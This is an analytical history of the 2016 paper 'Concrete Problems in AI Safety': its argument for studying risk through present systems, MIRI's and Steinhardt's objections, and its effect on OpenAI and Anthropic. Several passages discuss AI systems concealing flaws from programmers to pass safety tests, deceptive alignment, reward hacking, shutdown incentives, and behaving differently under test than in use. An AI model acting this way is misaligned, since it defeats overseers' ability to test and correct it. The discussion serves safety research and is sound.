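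"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" returns to speech for its proposed experiment, which is to train a first-rate recogniser on one standard dataset so that its confidence remains accurate on noisy and accented recordings. About 80% of the transcriptions it gives 80% confidence should be right, even if it reaches that level of confidence much less often than before. Its performance on the original data should not get worse. Unlike most of the other proposals, this one would need no toy environment, and a company that sold speech recognition in 2016 would have had reason to want such a recogniser whatever it thought about advanced AI.

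## The argument for studying long-term risks through present systems

Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments with blocks and vases, a pole on a cart and a speech recogniser. These systems posed no obvious danger, but the researchers also wanted their work to be relevant to machines far more capable than any in 2016. They therefore needed a reason to think that results from small systems would carry over to large ones.

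"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues briefly in its introduction that discussing accidents productively does not require extreme scenarios, and that practical problems in current machine learning are usually a better way to frame the subject. A later passage contrasts this approach with MIRI's and calls the empirical study of such problems "robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks". Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI by then, explained the reasoning in more detail in two interviews published in July 2017. The longer one is Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, recorded for a careers podcast. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who was looking into the risks of advanced AI, summarised the other in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017).

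### The premises

Put together, the paper and the interviews make an argument with four premises:

1. The same kinds of failure can occur in weak systems and in strong ones.
2. Researchers can provoke and study these failures in weak systems now, which they can't do with systems that nobody has built.
3. Experiments catch mistakes in long chains of reasoning that would otherwise go unnoticed.
4. What researchers learn from weak systems stays useful, with revisions, as systems get stronger.

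If all four are true, work on present systems prepares people for later ones.

Amodei told Wiblin that the same kind of thing could go wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI) as with a very simple agent playing a video game. Since nobody could build an AGI, nobody could do research on one, so he wanted a "short term bridge" to the subject, something conceptually similar that he could test. He said there was "a magic of empiricism", because people easily follow long chains of reasoning that they never tie back to reality.

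The premise that the work will remain useful is more of a hope. Amodei wanted "a thread running from long term to short term things", with researchers updating their techniques as systems became more powerful. His example was reinforcement learning, where the same framework covers an agent walking across a grid and an agent playing Go. The argument needs this premise because a failure might well recur in strong systems even if none of the remedies tested on weak ones still worked.

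### How well the premises hold

Distributional shift best supports the claim that weak and strong systems fail in the same way. Amodei had seen a speech recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American speech perform terribly with British and Indian accents. While he was at Google, its photo-captioning system labelled a black person a gorilla. The people in its training photographs were mostly white, and the system gave no warning that the new photograph was unlike them. An AGI trained in a simulation and then deployed in the real world would face the same difficulty. The formal definition of the problem does not depend on how capable the system is.

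Reward hacking fits the argument less well, because an agent has to be able to find the hack. Amodei and colleagues conceded that in the relatively simple systems of 2016 such problems might not occur, or that developers could correct them without much harm. If an advertising system has a bad feedback loop, for example, the company loses some revenue and replaces the system. They expected the problems to get worse with wider use of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. A worse failure can still be the same kind of failure, so this does not refute the premise, though a mild case may teach little about a severe one. Amodei claimed only that some failures occur in both present and more powerful systems, and he told Wiblin that there were also "almost certainly things that are very specific to powerful systems".

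Testing safety on weak systems can be hard in practice. OpenAI's Universe project connected learning agents to thousands of browser games. Amodei was excited about using it to test safety, because he could train an agent on one racing game and watch how it misbehaved in another. But the connection caused the many copies of the learning program to fall out of sync, which worked badly with the algorithms, and by mid-2017 OpenAI was playing down the project.

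Some failures may have no weak version that researchers can test in present systems. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 essay that the easiest route to very powerful AI probably leads to an AI takeover. In the appendices, she considered which experiments might change her mind and found it hard to describe a simple, realistic one. The failure she feared requires creativity and "situational awareness", roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are training it, and the models of 2022 had too little of either. Researchers can test for more failures as models improve, but at any given time there are some they cannot test for.

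If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the whole argument has only about a 35% chance of being right. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford who examined the classic arguments about AI risk in detail, thought that most of them relied on abstract notions such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. According to FHI's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, very few sceptical experts had written out, point by point, where they disagreed. An experiment can settle a step that this debate leaves unresolved, but only if the step predicts something about the system being tested, so results from an Atari game are not evidence for or against a step about a machine that understands its own training.

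Engineers can also check a system through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that it behaves as it should. Amodei and colleagues praise the engineers who did this for the US aircraft collision-avoidance system. But such proofs are often infeasible for modern machine learning, as the same passage notes, so researchers have to rely on tests.

There was little direct evidence in 2016 or 2017 that remedies for weak systems would keep working in strong ones. The argument Amodei gave Kaufman rests on a weaker and more plausible claim, that the field needs practice at specifying goals. An intelligent system predicts, acts and pursues goals. Researchers had worked mostly on prediction and action, because in problems such as Go or handwriting recognition the goal is easy to write down. Amodei thought much of the danger lay in reaching AGI while everyone was still new to specifying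 complicated goals. On this view, practice can be worthwhile even if every technique from 2017 falls out of use.

### If the work proves irrelevant

Amodei thought the research would be worthwhile even if the argument failed. When he and Christiano showed colleagues their work on learning from human preferences, some said that it was machine-learning research and that they didn't see how it connected to AGI. He told Wiblin that they might turn out to be right and that he would be "pretty happy in that world", because the work would still have been useful machine learning and nobody could have worked on safety until later anyway. If the work did prove relevant, the field would have a head start. Kaufman reports this as a rule that safety projects should be worth doing even for someone with no interest in the long term, because that keeps the research grounded and gives it a feedback loop.

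This argument leaves out the possibility that work on present systems might prove irrelevant while other research, such as MIRI's mathematics, would have helped. The field would then have lost years it could have spent on that research. Amodei gave this possibility little weight because he doubted that problems specific to powerful systems were within reach yet. It deserves more weight if they were.

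Kaufman also asked why anyone would need an altruistic reason to work on learning systems that do what people intend if companies already want them. Amodei replied that companies will do too little research on safety and transparency because its benefits are greater in the long run than in the short run, and that machine learning had many more promising directions than researchers to follow them. Useful research may also speed up AI in general, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks progress is already too fast. Amodei acknowledged that his own research might speed it up a little.

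### The tractability objection

Five weeks after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, MIRI announced its own machine-learning agenda and said it would spend about half its time on it. Its researchers accepted that present methods matter but disagreed with Amodei and colleagues about where to start. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) assume that future AI might be substantially similar to present-day machine learning and that AGI might come soon.

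MIRI's *New paper* (2016) contrasts two rules for choosing problems. Amodei and colleagues start with the long-term problems that apply most to today's systems, because those are the easiest to connect to existing research. MIRI's older agenda starts with the least understood problems, because those probably need the most work and are the most likely to change how people see the whole subject. The objection to the first rule is that how easy a problem is has no obvious connection to how important it is.

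The announcement also matches topics across the agendas, which makes it possible to see what the five problems leave out. Four of MIRI's eight new topics have rough counterparts among the five: impact measures (side effects), goals about the world instead of sensor readings (reward hacking), informed oversight (scalable oversight) and the detection of ambiguous cases (distributional shift). The other four have none. They are:

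- imitating a human expert faithfully;
- learning cautious concepts, so that a cooking robot with an empty fridge assumes that cats are not food;
- "mild optimization", in which a system stops once it has met its goal well enough;
- removing a system's incentives to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

The last of these is close to the old argument about the off switch. Amodei and colleagues call shutdown an interesting problem in its own right, but they do not give it a section or propose an experiment on it.

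MIRI's more serious worry was that tests on weak systems can mislead. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that learns a video game by maximising its score. If the program becomes good enough to find a glitch that gives unlimited points, it stops playing the game as its programmers intended, so greater ability has made it worse at the task. The paper concludes that a safety method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. One remedy in *Concrete Problems*, "adversarial blinding", seems to have this weakness. It would train an agent so that it can't understand how its reward is produced, which works only until the agent figures it out.

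Taylor and colleagues also consider systems that can represent what their programmers believe. If the programmers discover a defect in the objective function, they will repair it, and the system's current objective will probably go unmet. The system therefore has an incentive to conceal the defect. Suppose a sound system always passes a safety test, a weak flawed system fails it 90% of the time, and the chance of a flaw before the test is one half. A pass raises the probability that the system is sound to about 91%. If a flawed system is capable enough to hide its flaw every time, a pass leaves the probability at 50%, and the results on weak systems would not have revealed this problem with the test.

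They also wanted much stronger guarantees, of the form "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". The speech project in the 2016 paper aimed for accurate confidence. A recogniser could achieve that and still be of no use to someone who can't tolerate a single error.

Yudkowsky drew the bleakest conclusion in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a 2022 essay on MIRI's website. He thought people could solve the problem the way science usually solves things if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that nobody gets to retry after a sufficiently powerful system goes wrong. For decades researchers built neural networks with sigmoids, a type of mathematical function, before they found that a simpler one called the ReLU worked better. With AGI, he wrote, people will be using the equivalent of sigmoids "on the first critical try". He also complained that the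 field's incentives drew people to problems where success was easier. If researchers choose problems that give quick feedback, and the deadly failures give none until it is too late, a field can publish successes for years without getting closer to its goal.

### Replies to the objection

MIRI had also chosen problems for their tractability. Its earlier agenda, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, says that it covers problems its authors believed to be tractable, meaning open problems that "are concrete and admit immediate progress". It adds that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems, most of the remaining work was difficult if not impossible to begin. Both sides of the dispute therefore worked on problems where they thought they could make progress, MIRI's researchers through definitions and proofs and Amodei's group through experiments.

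Christiano had a different reply. According to *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), he did not take the lack of solutions so far as much evidence of how hard the problems were. He also thought that many algorithmic or theoretical problems were either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible. He named observations that might change his views, in particular whether future AI systems became deceptive and how they responded to simple oversight, so he expected useful warnings before the critical moment.

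I think the two sides really disagree about whether such warnings come in time. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 partly supports both. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and the company's existing tests had missed these failures. MIRI had predicted this problem with tests designed for weaker systems. But OpenAI was able to pause access, build new tests from the failures, add monitoring and then restore limited access. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a system so capable that there would be no second try, and an incident that people recover from can't show whether such a system will arrive without warning.

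The objection is also weaker if it concerns the balance of the whole field rather than any one paper. Taylor and colleagues called Amodei and colleagues' agenda valuable and expected the problem to need both theoretical and applied work. Amodei was content for others to look for the failures specific to powerful systems, which he called higher-hanging fruit.

### "More Is Different for AI"

In January 2022 Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, returned to the question in a series of blog posts called *More Is Different for AI*. He described two camps, engineers and philosophers. Engineers look at problems that are already serious in existing systems, or minor ones likely to get worse. Philosophers think about the limiting case of a very advanced system and are willing to use thought experiments that no current system could act out. Both camps think misspecified objectives are dangerous,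 but they disagree about other problems, such as robustness. Philosophers tend to expect that more data will fix a self-driving car's trouble with unfamiliar roads, and they worry more about tasks for which people could never supply the data.

Steinhardt had started out mostly on the engineering side, and his case for moving toward the philosophers is itself an argument from experience. The series takes its name from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. As Steinhardt (2022) explains in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Anderson argued that a change in quantity can produce unexpected changes in kind. Uranium, for example, sustains a chain reaction only when there is enough of it. Machine learning had already gone through such changes, as when large language models turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few examples. An engineer who takes the past as a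 guide should therefore expect more surprises, with future systems doing things that present ones don't.

Thought experiments are one way to guess what failures might be missing from present systems. Steinhardt (2022), in *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, works through one in detail. The series it belongs to takes seriously the possibility of "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well in training to preserve a different goal. Steinhardt concluded that some important failures will be absent from every existing system and may then appear too quickly for researchers to wait for them before responding. Steinhardt co-wrote the 2016 paper, so this is a considerable concession to MIRI. It implies that the premise that present and future systems share the same kinds of failure is false for some of the failures that matter.

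But he also thought that the philosophers undervalued data, because experimental findings often still hold after AI systems change in kind. His best case is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a neural network give the wrong answer. Networks had grown enormously and gained new abilities since researchers discovered these inputs in 2013, but as far as he knew every one was still vulnerable. The main partial remedy for all of them was also the same, which was to train on such inputs. This is better evidence for the premise that lessons last than anything available in 2016, although it covers less than ten years.

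He turned to biology for an example with a longer record. In the mid-twentieth century, the "phage group" chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, and some biologists doubted that anything so simple could teach them about complex organisms. The group's work helped to found molecular biology. One reader objected that these scientists already knew a good deal about complex organisms. The reader thought a better comparison would be an alien who studies *E. coli* to learn about intelligent life on Earth and concludes that intelligent life reproduces by splitting in two. The objection is a good one, because the phage group could check its findings against larger organisms, while nobody could check findings from present systems against AGI.

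Steinhardt did not think experiments would help against a deceptive system much smarter than people, because it might disguise whatever the experiments measured. He thought that it would already be too late once someone had built such a system, and that the job was to steer training away from producing one.

In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Jacob Steinhardt gave rough weights to the sources he relied on for predictions: 4 for current machine learning, 3 for the general study of complex systems, 2 for thought experiments and 0.3 for human beings, with a few minor sources besides. He gave humans so little weight partly because they are a single data point, as he told a reader of *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*. The weights total 10.7, so current systems, his largest source, make up about 37% and thought experiments about 19%.

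A reader of Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* pointed out that the evidence for sudden changes had all come from the engineering side, and asked whether philosophy had ever predicted anything better. Steinhardt answered that each approach had its own strengths. By his own estimate, machine learning usually relies on 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and he preferred something closer to half and half.

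### What a restatement can establish

The dispute so far has been about experiments, but the 2016 paper contained none. It restated concerns about advanced AI in the vocabulary and formal setting of current machine learning. Such a restatement can show, without an experiment, that a problem is well defined and that a failure is possible under an objective function that looks ordinary. In the delivery problem, for example, the best policy for an agent with no penalty for side effects is to break the vase. This result holds for any agent, weak or strong, that finds the best policy.

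The vase example doesn't show how often the failure will occur. That depends on how often designers write such objectives, how often something fragile is in the way and how often training finds the damaging route. The example doesn't show how severe the failure would be either, since the calculation is the same if the vase is replaced by a power line. Amodei and colleagues called small accidents "a very concrete threat" and said that the risk of larger ones was "more difficult to gauge".

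It is easier to show by argument that a remedy fails than that it works. Amodei and colleagues showed that a simple penalty on empowerment would not work by describing an agent whose button can cut power to a million houses, which counts as very little empowerment despite the huge impact. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar flaw in the passive baseline, using the example of an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back. Showing by argument that a remedy works requires a proof, like the one Orseau and Armstrong gave for interruptible agents, and such a proof applies to a real robot only as far as its assumptions are true of the robot.

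Experiments can supply some of what is missing, but the kind that Amodei and colleagues suggested for reward hacking would not show how often it occurs. They wanted experiments that would "induce the problem", for example by giving an agent a delusion box. If 30 agents in 100 used the box, researchers would know how agents behave when given one, but not how often anything like it turns up in ordinary use. In *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a later call for research proposals, Steinhardt asks instead for systematic measurement, so that people can hold models to a standard and compare the safety of different systems.

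The rarer failures are, the more trials it takes to measure their rate. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Amodei told Wiblin that self-driving cars had been 99.9% safe for almost a decade and needed to be 99.999% safe. If those are success rates per trial, about 3,000 clean trials would support the lower figure and about 300,000 the higher one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, warned in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that even after much safety research it could be hard to know whether the risk had gone down. The 300,000 trials are weak evidence of safety if conditions in use differ from those in the test, or if the system can distinguish testing from use.

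## What the authors and their colleagues say the paper did

Several people who wrote the paper, or worked with those who did, have said what they hoped it would do and what they think it did. Some spoke within weeks of publication, before they could know its effects. Others spoke years later, after Amodei, Olah and five other former OpenAI employees had founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. The early statements are good evidence of what people intended. The later ones can describe the paper's effects, but people who have done well tend to remember the beginning as more purposeful than it was.

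### The announcements of June 2016

OpenAI's announcement, which Christiano and Brockman signed, came closest to stating the paper's purpose plainly. They hoped the five problems would inspire more people to work on safety, at OpenAI or elsewhere, and invited readers to suggest future joint papers. They wrote that many machine-learning researchers "have wondered just how much safety research can be done ...". This doubt is the second claim in Ng's remark about Mars, that nobody could do useful work yet.

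Olah, writing for Google a day later, focused more on how people discussed AI safety. He wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that it was essential to ground it in real machine-learning research. He called the five problems minor at present but said they would matter for future systems. He said Google's researchers were eager to keep working with other groups, but did not say that Google would assign anyone to the problems.

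Christiano and Brockman reported that OpenAI was already adding some of the paper's problems to OpenAI Gym, its open-source collection of practice environments for reinforcement-learning agents. Amodei also mentioned this in a talk about the paper, which he and his colleagues had just published, saying that people at OpenAI had implemented a couple of the ideas within days. This was a small change, but it is the earliest effect on anyone's work that a participant reported, and it happened at a laboratory that had helped to write the paper.

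The first outside praise came from people with ties to the authors. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to judge how tractable the risks of advanced AI were, and as a guide to the research his organisation would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. Krakovna called the paper a milestone, writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had supported Christiano's work on it. Their praise shows what two funders of safety research wanted to see, but it is poor evidence that the paper had persuaded anyone sceptical of the subject.

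### What Amodei said that summer

Amodei gave his talk while he was still at Google Brain, at a meeting where other speakers had also discussed safety. He said he agreed with much of the Mars remark by Ng, his former boss at Baidu. He thought it was too early to work directly on superintelligence, because he did not know what such systems would look like. But he argued that even if overpopulation on Mars is not worth worrying about yet, people can and should study overpopulation on Earth, and some of what they learn may apply to Mars if anyone ever goes there. He therefore asked sceptics to agree only that present systems had safety problems worth studying.

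At the end of August, Conn (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, an interview in which Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked most of the questions. Amodei, by then at OpenAI, said he had wanted to review the scattered research in one place and add an agenda for future work. He described the reaction to the paper as "extremely positive", more so than he had expected.

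By Amodei's account, journalists wrote about serious engineers working out what might go wrong, under headlines such as "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns", mostly without mentioning the Terminator. People who worried about long-term risks also liked the paper, although it dealt with nearer-term problems. Amodei thought many of Bostrom's scenarios were what the five problems would look like in a system more powerful than people, so he described his disagreement with that group as tactical.

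Amodei's main example from the third group, AI researchers, was Oren Etzioni, who had publicly opposed talk of long-term AI risk but had told a reporter that Amodei and his colleagues were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei believed that doubts like Etzioni's came largely from vagueness about how anyone would work on the problem, and that his group had now posed it in a form that a researcher could write a paper about.

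Etzioni's praise shows that the authors could discuss accidents without putting off a critic of superintelligence talk, but it doesn't show that they changed his mind, because he had co-written the 1994 "call to arms" and so had wanted research of this kind for more than twenty years.

Baum also asked whether anyone had said that researchers should ignore safety and focus on making AI more capable. Amodei had never met anyone who said so. Baum suggested that indifference might be the larger obstacle. When Baum was an engineer and raised social questions, his colleagues would listen and then tell him to get back to work. Amodei had come across this attitude too, but he did not much mind if even a large part of the field shared it, as long as enough other people worked on the problems. He thought that too few people had been working on them a year earlier.

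Amodei said in the interview that since he joined OpenAI, a number of people, some of them new to machine learning, had told him they wanted to work on these topics. This is the interview's only sign that anyone's research plans had changed, and he did not say how many people there were or whether the paper had prompted them. The praise he reported is even weaker evidence, since researchers can approve of a paper without changing their own work. He also committed to following the agenda with papers that tackled the problems in real systems, a commitment others could later check.

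### Doubts inside OpenAI

In July 2017, after a year at OpenAI, Amodei gave Wiblin a more mixed account. He said most of his colleagues thought safety issues were worth thinking about, but many did not know whether anyone could work on them yet. He had been trying to show them that it was possible, with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and with the new experiments on learning from human preferences. Some colleagues told him they now saw how safety work could be done. Others saw only ordinary machine learning in the work, and he planned to write another paper explaining to them how it was supposed to bear on AGI.

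This is the most useful of the early statements. Amodei said that the doubt Christiano and Brockman had described in June 2016 was still common thirteen months later inside OpenAI, a laboratory with a stated concern for safety. He was recruiting for his safety team and speaking to possible applicants, so he had a reason to describe the laboratory as convinced.

His answer also makes it hard to credit the 2016 paper with persuading the colleagues who did change their minds. He described the reactions to two papers together, and the second reported experiments in which agents learned real tasks. A colleague who said "now I see how it can be done" may have been persuaded by the second paper's simulated robot doing a backflip. Whatever effect the restatement had on its own, it had not settled the question at OpenAI.

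Amodei was also franker with Wiblin about why he had wanted to write the paper. He had started his explanation to Baum with speech recognisers that failed on unfamiliar accents, but he told Wiblin first about the existing AI safety community, whose way of putting things he had disliked for some time. He said they discussed AGI in very abstract terms, with many unstated assumptions and little that anyone could act on. He also said that most machine-learning researchers thought AI safety meant a fear of malevolent machines, and that those who knew better still worried that talking about safety would feed that fear.

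He called this "a silly state of affairs". He said researchers could make systems safer without encouraging such fears, and could even do work that ultimately pointed toward AGI, but they shouldn't mention AGI with every other word. The two explanations are compatible, and the speech recogniser was a real problem that he had worked on. But the second explanation shows that he chose the paper's modest language partly with its readers in mind. He gave it within a year or so of publication, long before anyone was writing the history of the subject.

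### Recollections after 2021

In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, listed the paper among the safety projects that members of the founding group had worked on before they started the company. The founders have an obvious reason to remember the paper as a first step toward Anthropic, though only two of the seven helped write it.

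In the same interview, Dario Amodei said that some models now had at least a few of the properties that worried him about future systems, but that this had become true only in the last couple of years and perhaps was not true five years earlier, in 2017. That year, he had told Wiblin that experiments on the systems of the day could serve as a bridge to AGI. He did not withdraw that argument, but if no model in 2017 had the properties that mattered, those systems were further from AGI than he had suggested.

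Christiano gives the paper even less of a role. After he left OpenAI in 2021 to set up the non-profit Alignment Research Center, TIME asked him how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had developed. In this method, a model trained on people's judgements supplies the reward. He named two sources. The first was his own long-running thinking about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, in which RLHF had stood out as an early and natural step. The second was work by other researchers, especially in robotics, on learning values from people, normally in much simpler settings.

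Christiano did not mention "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he had co-written. When Wiblin asked whether OpenAI had made progress on the paper's problems, Amodei had cited the same preference experiments as progress on reward hacking and oversight. TIME condensed its interview with Christiano, so the omission proves little by itself. But Christiano was one of the method's principal architects, and his account of how he arrived at it does not depend on the paper. His account makes the paper and the experiments look more like two products of the same concern than like cause and effect.

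Christiano also told TIME that he had spent four years on experiments, although his strength was theory, because empirical research on alignment was undeveloped and he could help it get started at OpenAI. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had identified the same gap in 2016, and his account suggests that the paper had not filled it by the time he joined OpenAI in 2017.

### "Almost a kind of political project"

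The fullest account of how the paper came about is in a filmed conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, which the company published. They were looking back at least seven years, since one of them mentions a visit to the White House in 2023. A founder who had joined OpenAI in 2016, as roughly its twentieth employee, recalled that the paper had seemed like the first mainstream one on AI safety and asked for the story behind it.

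Amodei said he had been putting off another project, which he had since forgotten. He and Olah decided to write down the open problems in AI safety and tie them to the machine learning of the time. Making that connection was "almost a strange idea" then.

Another founder remembered the paper as more deliberate, "almost a kind of political project" at a time when many people did not take safety seriously. He said the goal was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable, often ones already in the literature, and then to recruit credible people at different institutions as authors. He spent a long time talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

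The speaker is almost certainly Olah. Amodei had just said that "Chris knows the story", and the two of them are the only founders of Anthropic who co-wrote the paper. A machine-made transcript of the Anthropic conversation also gives this passage the same speaker label as the man the others call Chris. That label would not be enough on its own, because the transcript also gives it to the founder who asked the question.

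The authors thank colleagues at Google Brain in the paper, which is consistent with Olah's account. They may also have given so much space to safe exploration and distributional shift, which had few opponents, because they wanted agreement.

It changes how one should read the title page, however. If Olah and Amodei recruited co-authors partly because their names and employers would carry weight, the list shows how well they organised support and is weaker evidence of how widespread the view already was. In 2016, six names from four institutions could suggest that researchers in different places had reached the same view independently. Amodei encouraged that reading when he told Baum that the authors all found they had the same general perspective, which may well be true.

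Olah then said that the paper "hasn't held up that well" as a list of problems, and that they were "not really the right problems". But he thought it had been a pretty important moment as a consensus-building exercise, which established that there was something real to take seriously.

Olah's criticism deserves more weight than his praise. He had little to gain by saying in his own company's film that he had chosen the wrong problems, especially after telling Google's readers in 2016 that these problems would be very important. His claim about consensus lets him credit the paper with a success even if its contents have dated, and it is much harder to check. He named nobody who had changed their mind. The 20 conversations were about whether to publish, and a researcher could support publication without ever working on safety.

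He did not say which problems would have been the right ones. Amodei had told Wiblin in 2017 that the paper left out the transparency of neural networks, meaning the study of why a network does what it does. This was Olah's own speciality at Google, and none of the five problems is about it. He may have been thinking of that or of something else.

Other parts of the conversation suggest that any new consensus was limited. Amodei remembered that in 2014 there were "some things you couldn't say", and he thought AI researchers remained averse to risk until about 2022. A founder who had come from physics blamed the "AI winter", a slump in funding and confidence after earlier promises failed. He said it had left researchers feeling that ambitious ideas were not allowed. To care about safety, he added, one had to believe that AI could become very powerful. If that mood lasted until 2022, the paper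 cannot have ended it, though it may have made safety easier to discuss within a smaller circle.

One founder had tried to get into AI safety in 2016 without being strong in mathematics. Some people said this would require great skill in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, and others said no dramatic advance in AI was likely. Staff at OpenAI said that an engineer could help with safety by doing engineering, and that answer led to a job. Their view is very close to the paper's outlook, but the founder, in telling the story, credited the people who replied and did not mention the paper.

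In the same film, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, said that other laboratories had copied the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, "almost immediately". Someone who had helped to start similar tests disputed this in a comment on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a post that collects and criticises passages from the film. The commenter wrote that the idea seemed to have come from their own team. They accepted that it might have come from Anthropic, but knew of no near-copy of the Red Team elsewhere. Olah's account of Google Brain also needs checking, ideally by some of the 20 researchers he spoke to.

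### DeepMind's missing witnesses

There is little testimony about the paper's influence at DeepMind. Neither Jan Leike nor Shane Legg, two of the researchers best placed to know, appears to have discussed it publicly. The closest account is a June 2016 post by Krakovna, who later did safety research at DeepMind. She wrote it for the Future of Life Institute on the day of Google's announcement, too early to describe the paper's effects.

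Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that OpenAI and DeepMind had a similar focus on safety and that each had a safety team. Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic of DeepMind had just worked with Amodei and Christiano on the preference experiments. So people at DeepMind were willing to collaborate on two of the paper's problems within a year of its publication. As an OpenAI researcher, Amodei could not say whether they would have done so without the paper, and Legg had been concerned about AI long before it.

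## Hiring, teams and funding at the three labs, 2016 to 2021

Senior people at all three laboratories knew about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" before it came out. Amodei and colleagues thank 29 people in their acknowledgements. Nine gave "detailed feedback and suggestions", among them Legg and Orseau of DeepMind, Sutskever of OpenAI and Greg Corrado of Google Brain. The other twenty, including Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, and Brockman of OpenAI, contributed discussion and comments. Greg Wayne, a DeepMind researcher, suggested training an agent so that an observer can easily work out its goal from its actions, one of the paper's remedies for side effects.

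The people thanked in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" already knew the subject before it was published, and the laboratories also influenced the paper. The acknowledgements include people who later took safety jobs. Krakovna went to DeepMind, and Jared Kaplan, a physicist, co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy is also thanked, so the authors, their employers and a major funder were already in touch. Being thanked doesn't show that someone agreed with the paper or meant to hire anyone to work on the problems it describes.

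### OpenAI's first safety researchers

Brockman tried to recruit Dario Amodei for OpenAI's founding team in 2015, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin that To Vima reprinted. Amodei's sister Daniela had worked under Brockman at Stripe, a payments company, and in the Anthropic founders' film she recalled telling Brockman that her brother was the smartest person she knew. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), Dario went to the dinner where Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others discussed the new laboratory. He was unsure about joining and went to Google Brain instead, but changed his mind ten months later.

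Christiano did less than half of his work on the paper at OpenAI, according to its acknowledgements, so he must have started there by June 2016, when the paper appeared. In an undated notice, *Team update*, Brockman welcomed him as a Berkeley PhD student who had "written extensively about AI safety".

Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016. OpenAI's announcement listed his speech-recognition system first and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" second. It also introduced Jack Clark, who had written about the paper as a journalist, as OpenAI's new director of strategy and communications. OpenAI evidently counted the paper as a credential, but Brockman had wanted to hire Amodei before the paper existed.

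OpenAI's safety team grew slowly. The laboratory had 45 people in early 2017, when its *Team update* described fifteen newcomers. Many were engineers or roboticists, and none of the fifteen descriptions mentions safety. Christiano was one of seven former interns who became full-time staff about the same time. Tom Brown, one of the fifteen, soon worked with him and Amodei on the human-preferences experiments.

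In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. Amodei and Christiano had both helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" a year earlier, and OpenAI was the laboratory most committed to its agenda. It then had about 55 staff. Amodei also said that three or four people there did technical safety work, so the share was between 4% and 7%, depending on whom one counts. He spent part of his own time on other machine-learning research and on how AI laboratories might cooperate.

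The topics studied by OpenAI's safety team partly overlapped with the paper's. In November 2017, TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* introduced Amodei as team lead for safety research and gave the team's two areas as robustness and alignment. His speaker biography for Microsoft Research's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei* lists more specific topics, including safe exploration, ways to involve people in training reinforcement-learning agents, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Safe exploration is one of the paper's five problems and involving people in training is close to another, scalable oversight, but interpretability is not among the five. Interpretability became a separate team when Olah moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in October 2018. Four of the paper's six authors (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Schulman) then worked at OpenAI,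 compared with Schulman and a part-time Christiano in June 2016.

### Language models and the safety team

The 2016 paper is mostly about agents that act in an environment, and the team's first experiments used such agents. By 2019 Amodei and several colleagues were working on large language models, which learn to predict text. They helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and they studied "scaling laws", the regular improvement in a model's performance as its size, training data and computing power increase.

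One founder in the Anthropic film said the scaling research "was done as part of the safety team" that Amodei had started. The group believed forecasting AI progress would help get people to take them and safety seriously. According to the film, they also wanted to train language models with RLHF, but needed bigger models because those of the time were not capable enough for it to work. One speaker called this "the whole reason for scaling these models up".

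The speakers run a company that sells large language models, so they have an interest in remembering scaling as safety work. Amodei also had an earlier reason to believe in scaling. At Baidu, which he joined in November 2014, he and his colleagues found that speech recognition improved steadily as they used larger models and more data. "It had a big impact on me, because I saw these very smooth trends," he told Big Technology. OpenAI researchers outside the safety team also helped build the models. Alec Radford laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Sutskever directed the laboratory's research jointly with Amodei.

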